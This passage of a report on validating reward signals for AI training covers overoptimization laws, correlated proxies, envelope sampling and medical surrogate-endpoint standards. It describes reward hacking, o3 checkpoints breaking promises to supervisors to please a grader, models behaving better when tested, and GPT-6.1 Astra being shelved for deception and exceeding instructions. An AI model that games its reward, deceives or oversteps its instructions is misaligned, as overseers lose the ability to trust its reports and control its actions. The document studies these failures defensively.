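The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve had this form:

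gain in gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at ln d = a/b − 1. The gain falls back to zero at ln d = a/b. Whatever the constants are, d at that point is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and is gone by about 55.

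Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from the training and peaked at a similar divergence, so a developer who moves to a larger model shouldn't expect to train it harder on the same signal. Reinforcement learning also needed more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same amount of optimisation, so a divergence that was safe for one method is a poor guide to the other. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so in their experiments it may have helped no more than stopping earlier would have.

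Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality for DPO and similar methods. The formula from 2022 fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

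A developer would like to know in advance how far a policy can move from its starting point before human ratings peak, given a set of preference data. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), earlier researchers mostly took the reward model as given and didn't study this question. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for it. Until someone establishes one for human ratings, the developer has to find the peak by having people rate outputs from several stages of a training run.

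### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. Under these definitions, a signal can track the true reward before training and still produce a worse model when used for training.

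One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. Cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left the cars on the ramps stuck. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on human driving could not have revealed the problem.

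In their experiment with language models, a large reward model supplied the "true" score and a smaller one was the proxy:

| Policy | True score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 16.37 |
| Trained with no penalty | 9.16 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Trained with a chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

The penalties prevented a disaster but brought only a small gain. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the chi-squared penalty because it rises much faster for responses that the base policy would rarely write, but its advantage over the KL penalty here is smaller than the variation between random seeds. The table also shows each penalty at its best strength, which a developer couldn't identify without knowing the true score. The researchers didn't train a policy on the larger model's scores for comparison because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that model as well.

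### A rare error under strong pressure

The stylised model of Dandapanthula and colleagues also shows how suddenly a signal can fail. In this model, the judge scores bad responses at +1 instead of −1 and correctly scores good ones at 0. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is bad, instead of one in 100. The judge is wrong by 2 points on that response and right on the others, so its mean squared error is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004.

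Dandapanthula and colleagues measure optimization pressure as one divided by the weight of the KL penalty, so a pressure of 10 corresponds to a weight of 0.1. By the same calculation as before, training that reaches its optimum gives:

share of bad responses = 0.001 × e^pressure ÷ (0.999 + 0.001 × e^pressure)

The last column applies the earlier formula for the residual test, treating the judge's score as the prediction.

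| Pressure | Bad responses | Judge's average score | True average | Ratings needed to detect the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001 | −0.001 | About 7,800 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.02 | −0.02 | About 390 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.13 | −0.13 | About 53 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.52 | −0.52 | Fewer than 10 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.96 | −0.96 | Fewer than 10 |

A validation study on the starting policy would almost certainly miss this error, but the same study on a moderately trained policy would easily find it before most of the damage is done. It therefore makes sense to spend some of the ratings budget on checkpoints during training, when the judge's errors have become common enough to detect.

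In this model, the judge's scores are perfectly negatively correlated with true value because good responses don't vary. If the true value of good responses instead varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge scores them all correctly, its scores correlate with true value at 0.82 on the starting policy. Most developers would be very happy with that correlation, but at a pressure of 10, 93% of the responses are still bad.

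### Rating the responses that training would produce

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose a different way of choosing which responses people should rate before the final training run. They prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of one trained on the true reward:

shortfall ≤ ½ × pressure × coverage factor × variance of the corrected judge's error

The variance is measured on the responses that people rated. The coverage factor is large if training could produce some response much more often than it appears in the rated sample. If raters see only the starting policy's responses, bad ones make up 0.1% of what they see but could end up as 96% of the output, more than 900 times their share of the rated sample.

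Their method, envelope sampling, keeps this factor as low as possible. For each response, it finds the highest probability that a policy could give the response if trained on any reward within a set distance of the judge. The higher this probability, the more likely the response is to go to the raters. In practice, the developer first trains a throwaway policy against the uncorrected judge and draws responses from it, keeping rarer ones with higher probability. After people rate the kept responses, the developer corrects the judge and starts the real training from the original model.

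Rating the throwaway policy's responses directly is simpler but can miss errors. Suppose the judge overrates two equally rare kinds of bad response, scoring one at 1 and the other at 0.5. At a pressure of 10, the first becomes e^5, or about 148, times as common as the second. Raters would see almost only the first kind, and after the developer fixed it, the next training run could exploit the second. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that favouring rarer responses was necessary when the judge overrated different bad responses by different amounts.

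The researchers tested the method on trivia questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The starting model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the starting model's answers left the error rate above 33%. Using 256 labels from envelope sampling instead reduced it to 2.1%. The model could choose only between the right answer and the user's, and they calculated the effect of optimisation instead of training the model.

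In the other experiment, which did involve training, a small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored how complete the notes were. The judge overrated notes that included invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. The researchers had another model rewrite the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes, then trained the note writer against the new rubric.

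| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality of notes (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labelled notes from the starting model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labelled notes from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Completeness scores rose in both training runs, so the judge's own scores wouldn't have shown which one had gone wrong. Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but it improved quality by only 0.007 over the untrained model. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the quality ratings because the researchers couldn't get physicians to review thousands of notes.

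The guarantee assumes that both the true reward and the corrected judge are within a set distance of the original judge, an assumption that Dandapanthula and colleagues say "typically cannot be verified". To check it, a developer would need to know the judge's errors on all the responses that training could produce, including ones that nobody has rated. If some error is larger than the assumed distance, the rated sample may contain too few responses with that error to reveal it. The method also requires an extra training run.

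### Errors that training may not reach

The stylised model assumes that training reaches its optimum, but real training often stops well before that. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. They prove that if a reward is wrong only about very improbable responses, the policy stays close to one trained on the true reward for a limited time, because a response has little influence on training while the policy hardly ever writes it.

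By their formula, the safe period grows only with the logarithm of how rare the errors are, so each time errors become 1,000 times rarer, it lengthens by the same amount. An error on one response in 1,000 is too common to ignore, because a training run with 30,000 prompts and four responses to each would include about 120 such responses even if they never became more common. An error on one response in ten million would probably never come up.

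Shang and colleagues also prove that some reward errors help. A policy that often writes mediocre answers and seldom writes excellent ones can get stuck on the mediocre ones for a long time, because they score above its average. A reward that wrongly gives mediocre answers a low score steers the policy away from them. Partial credit for partly correct answers can therefore slow learning if the starting policy writes many more partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

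The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, but experiments with language models gave their conclusions some support. Accuracy measures that accounted for how harmful each error was usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. An error's harm depends on the starting policy and the training method as well as the signal, so a signal that was harmless in one run may be dangerous in a longer one, or with a starting model that more often produces responses the signal overrates.

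### Models that side with their grader

Training can also teach a model to pay attention to how it is graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, such a model behaves just like one that helps regardless of what the grader rewards. In an example from the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

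To separate the two motives, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For a second copy, they swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what each side wanted and never showed a model acting on those preferences. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model may suspect a test.

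They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its coding task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
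| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. In a second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, the gap also grew from small early in the run to large late in the run. The researchers found the same trend when they averaged 14 tests on harmless choices of coding style. The model increasingly sided with the grader over the run, while its preferences between users, leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little.

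This matters because rechecking a signal is itself a form of grading. If a policy behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, the average residual could be zero on test prompts and well below zero in ordinary use. A developer can reduce this risk by having people rate a random sample of real conversations instead of a prepared set of prompts. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this, and it wouldn't help if the policy assumed that every conversation was graded.

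The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and inconsistent. The method may also stop working on more capable models if they detect that someone has altered their beliefs. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the figures don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

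## How much evidence each use requires

None of these rechecks can prove that a signal is safe, so a developer has to decide how much evidence is enough for the intended use. A misleading reward that appears only on a monitoring dashboard may waste a few hours of someone's time, but one that decides a release could give millions of people a worse model. Medical agencies make similar distinctions when they license drugs and decide whether to pay for them.

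### Three levels of evidence

Many countries have a health technology assessment agency, which advises the health system on whether a treatment is worth its price. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, widely accepted by these agencies, for grading surrogates. The last column extends the framework to rewards by analogy.

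| Level | Evidence in medicine | Equivalent for a combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (weakest) | Knowledge of the disease makes the surrogate plausible | A reason to think each signal measures something users need |
| 2 | The surrogate predicts the outcome for individual patients | The reward agrees with people on single responses |
| 1 (strongest) | Effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome across randomised trials | Gains in reward predict gains in human judgment across training runs |

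Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues (2026) write in *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* that biological plausibility is necessary but not sufficient. If good data show no relationship between surrogate and outcome, even a convincing biological rationale no longer counts. For some rare diseases, though, plausibility is the only evidence available. They also warn that survival forecasts based on level 2 evidence are especially vulnerable to the surrogate paradox.

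Level 1 evidence applies only to the kind of treatment it came from. LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular death with statins, but Taylor and colleagues note that it seems less predictive with fibrates, another class of cholesterol drug.

The rate at which kidney function declines is one of the few surrogates with strong evidence at every level. Across 66 randomised trials, treatment effects on this rate over three years accounted for 97% of the variation in effects on the clinical outcome (95% interval 82% to 100%). A drug that slowed the yearly decline by 0.75 units reduced the rate of clinical events by about 23% on average. However, the clinical outcome usually included not only dialysis and transplants but also very low kidney function and a doubling of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. The surrogate and the outcome therefore partly measured the same thing,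 which probably raised the 97% figure. A developer would have the same problem if the human raters could see the judge's score.

### Validated and "reasonably likely" surrogates

In principle, a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit can support only accelerated approval from the FDA, while a validated surrogate, which has been shown to predict that benefit, can support ordinary approval.

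In practice, the FDA doesn't apply the distinction very strictly. Bujkiewicz and colleagues report that about 60% of the new drugs it approved over two decades relied on surrogates, and that most surrogates behind its approvals lacked high-level evidence of validation. AI developers could easily become lax in the same way and treat a reward as validated because they have used it for a long time.

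### Numerical cut-offs

Most assessment agencies have no detailed rules. *Informed decision‐making* cites a survey of 73 agencies in which only 29 had guidance that mentioned surrogates. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) is the only one that sets a numerical minimum. *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis for the predictive value* sets out its rules for the correlation between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome:

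- If the lower confidence limit is above 0.85 and the studies are reliable, the surrogate is valid.
- If the upper confidence limit is below 0.7, the surrogate can't be validated.
- In all other cases, IQWiG uses the surrogate threshold effect.

This standard is very hard to meet. By the usual formula for the interval around a correlation, 15 trials would need a correlation of 0.95 to pass, and a correlation of 0.90 would pass only with 86 trials. A developer with 12 training runs would need a correlation of about 0.96, and one with five runs would need 0.99. The correlation of 0.77 from Frick and colleagues' nine reward models would be inconclusive.

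*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out that the cutoffs are arbitrary, since nothing changes for patients when a lower limit rises from 0.84 to 0.86. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* notes that IQWiG didn't specify whether its cutoffs applied to the correlation or its square. Taylor and colleagues read 0.85 as a correlation, which makes R² 0.72. If 0.85 were R², the correlation would have to be 0.92.

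Another objection is that good surrogates will usually fail the threshold test. In *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, Buch and Schönstein (2025) simulated sets of five trials with 1,000 patients each, in which the drug cut both progression and deaths by 30%. Although the surrogate was strongly correlated with the outcome, it passed the test at the strictest level only about 40% of the time. Buch and Schönstein work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from an easier test, but their simulation does support the objection when there are few trials.

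IQWiG's approach is less rigid than these objections suggest. Its *General Methods* (2025) acknowledges that no criterion for validity is generally accepted. IQWiG also grades its conclusions as "proof", an "indication" or a "hint", so weaker evidence can still support a weaker conclusion. The threshold test requires a 95% prediction interval for proof but only an 80% one for a hint. In the earlier example with four training runs, switching to an 80% interval would lower the threshold from a gain of 0.37 to about 0.14.

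Buch and Schönstein mention the more radical change of using the central prediction and ignoring the interval. In the same example, the line predicts an improvement of 1.35 points even when the reward doesn't rise, so every policy would pass, including run 6, which people liked less than the baseline. It is frustrating that good surrogates often fail the test that uses the interval, but the remedy is to run more trials or draw a more cautious conclusion.

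Guidance from the Decision Support Unit of NICE, Britain's agency, suggests instead that cut-offs for the correlation may be unnecessary, and that the focus should be on the predictions and their uncertainty. This approach suits developers better, because including a few very bad runs can raise a correlation. A fixed cut-off has the advantage that nobody can move it after seeing the results, but a developer can get the same benefit by writing down, before training, the smallest improvement in human ratings that the prediction interval must exceed.

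### A proposed scale for four uses

The following proposed scale adapts the medical levels to four uses of a combined reward. No agency or developer has tested it. The numbers are illustrative and assume ratings like those in the earlier examples.

| Use | Minimum evidence | Human labels | Result that ends the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Plausibility, and agreement with people on single responses | 500 pairs at the start, then 50 a week | Accuracy below 55% on the latest 500 pairs |
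| Choosing between checkpoints | Human ratings of early and late checkpoints from a similar run | 425 comparisons between the chosen checkpoint and an earlier one | People clearly prefer the earlier checkpoint |
| Training | Trial-level evidence from about a dozen runs, including one as long as the planned run | 170 ratings at each of several checkpoints | Reward rises while human ratings fall |
| Deciding on release | A direct human comparison with the current model, with the reward as supporting evidence | 1,700 comparisons, plus 3,000 answers to risky prompts | A vital component falls below its minimum, or the human result falls outside the range the reward predicted |

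Monitoring needs the least evidence because people use the reward only to choose which conversations to read. An accuracy of 55% on 500 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing. The weekly pairs should come from randomly chosen conversations, because people who read only flagged conversations won't find the problems the reward misses.

When a developer uses the reward to choose between checkpoints, the worst likely result is a somewhat worse model than they could have had. But late checkpoints are the most likely to exploit the reward, so validating the reward only on early ones isn't enough.

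Training puts the most optimization pressure on the signal, but the proposal requires less evidence for it than for a release because the developer can still discard a bad policy before anyone uses it. Medical standards for surrogates are similarly looser in early trials. Manyara and colleagues consider surrogates well suited to trials that only help researchers decide whether a larger one is worth running.

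Training can produce faults that tests miss, so having people test the result is not enough to justify training on an arbitrary signal. Late checkpoints of o3, for example, chose whatever they predicted their grader would favor. A dozen runs is a lot for a small team, which could use small models for most of them, or train briefly with a strong penalty and spend the money on rating the result.

For a release, 1,700 comparisons measure the win rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. If people find no dangerous answers among 3,000 responses to risky prompts, the true rate on such prompts is probably below one in 1,000. The reward could replace the comparisons for routine updates if the gain in reward exceeds a threshold calculated from many past updates of the same kind, but it shouldn't replace the check for dangerous answers.

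Assessment agencies often ask a company to recalculate a drug's value on the assumption that it doesn't lengthen life. Before a release, a developer can similarly ask whether the new model would still be worth releasing if human ratings turned out not to have improved. It might be, for instance, if it costs half as much to run. If the whole case for release depends on the predicted improvement, the developer needs better evidence of that improvement.

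### Confirmatory studies and withdrawal

Accelerated approval has two safeguards, the confirmatory study and the possibility of withdrawal. Payers have a similar arrangement called managed access, in which the health system pays for the drug while the company collects more data. Bujkiewicz and colleagues also describe proposals for "living" assessments, which agencies would update as results arrive.

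Both safeguards tend to be slow, as with voxelotor and the cancer drugs that were still unresolved after five years. A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a study that might end its sales.

For a language model, a confirmatory study could take weeks. The developer could keep a random 5% of users on the old model, so that the two groups are comparable. Each week for four weeks, people who don't know which model is which would compare the two models' answers to 425 randomly chosen prompts from real conversations, for a total of 1,700 comparisons. The developer could also survey both groups two weeks after a conversation to find out whether the advice worked.

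Developers should plan how to withdraw a new model before they release it. The plan should name who can order a withdrawal and what result triggers one, and the old model should stay ready to run. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o in 2025. A stricter plan would restore the old model automatically on a fixed date unless the study had succeeded by then. This removes the incentive to delay the study, but users could lose a good model because a report was late.

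A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because other people have copies. The evidence for such a release has to be complete beforehand.

### What a validation report should contain

Researchers often report little about whether a trial's surrogate is valid. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of trials from 2005 and 2006 in which 109 used a surrogate as the primary outcome, and only 37 of those included any discussion of its validity. Their checklist, CONSORT-Surrogate, adds 11 items to the standard checklist for trial reports, and a companion, SPIRIT-Surrogate, covers trial plans. The table adapts the main items to a combined reward.

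| What trialists should report | What a developer could report |
|---|---|
| That the primary outcome is a surrogate, and what it stands for | The formula and weights of the reward, and the human judgment it should predict |
| Why they used a surrogate | The cost and time of collecting the human judgment directly |
| Evidence that the surrogate is valid in this setting, or that there is none | Results at both levels, with the base models, prompts and training methods they came from |
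| Whether the trial was large enough to show an effect that predicts benefit | The gain in reward, compared with the surrogate threshold effect |
| Effects on every part of a composite | The change in every signal |
| Whether the trial could detect harms | How many responses people checked, and the rarest harm they could have found |
| Plans to verify the result on the target outcome | The date and design of the confirmatory study |
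| Whether participants knew about the surrogate | What the developer told users and raters |
| Access to the data | Scores and ratings for every run, including failed ones |

The plan, which the developer writes before the study, should also list the other signals they considered and why they rejected them. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the reward was the first one tested or the best of 20.

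To show evidence of validity, Manyara and colleagues recommend reporting the slope of the line with its confidence interval, the strength of the association, and either the threshold effect or prediction intervals. The checklist allows a developer with no trial-level evidence to say so, which is more useful to a reader than a long account of how well the judge agrees with people on single responses.

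Manyara and colleagues couldn't find a published trial that properly described telling participants about the surrogate, so they wrote their own example of such a description.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results on alignment tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company had planned to launch it in October. People expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

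*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Astra 6.1 was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model.

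This resembles a minimum level for an essential component. A model that never gives up will finish more tasks, so a combined score based mostly on task completion could have risen while honesty got worse. OpenAI apparently didn't let the gain in finished tasks make up for the loss of honesty. By contrast, it had launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite its testers' doubts.

Alignment tests are surrogates too, for how a model will behave in use. Jain's statement includes no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how well the tests predict harm or how close the model came to passing. But stopping a release takes less evidence than approving one. If the tests were wrong about GPT-6.1 Astra, users went some months without a better model. IQWiG applies a similar asymmetry and never accepts an effect on an inadequately validated surrogate as proof of benefit, however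 large the effect.

Jackson thinks OpenAI decided correctly but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision. In medicine, the company that developed a drug doesn't decide whether to approve it. An outside body would be less tempted than the developer to accept weak evidence for a model that was very expensive to train. It would need access to unreleased models and the test results, and it would have to work much faster than a drug regulator.

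### The cost of waiting and the cost of error

Economists use value of information analysis to decide whether more evidence is worth its cost. It compares the expected result of deciding now with the expected result of deciding after a study. Bujkiewicz and colleagues recommend it for deciding whether to extend a trial or do more research after a drug is on the market.

Suppose a new policy will be in use for 12 weeks. It has an 80% chance of being better than the old one, which would be worth $1 million over that time, and a 20% chance of being worse, which would cost $3 million. A two-week study gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether the policy is better or worse. The table shows the expected value of three choices, excluding the study's price. In the first column, the harm builds up steadily while the policy is in use. In the second, it all happens soon after release.

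| | Harm builds up steadily | Harm happens at once |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a study | $0.20 million | $0.20 million |
| Release now and study for two weeks | $0.58 million | $0.13 million |
| Study for two weeks, then decide | $0.55 million | $0.54 million |

If the harm builds up steadily, as with slightly worse writing advice, it makes little difference whether the study comes before or after the release, as long as the developer acts on the result. If the harm happens at once and can't be undone, as with a leaked database or a dangerous dose, withdrawing the release comes too late, so the study has to come first.

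If the study took ten of the 12 weeks, however, waiting for it would be worth only $0.11 million even with steady harm, which is less than releasing without a study would be worth. Accelerated approval was meant for this situation.

AI developers are seldom in that position. Their users already have the current model, so a two-week delay usually means only that they wait longer for the new model's improvements. The main exception is a new model that fixes a dangerous fault in the current one. Users would be exposed to the fault for as long as the study ran, so it is probably better to release the fix after a short check for new harms and run the full study afterwards.
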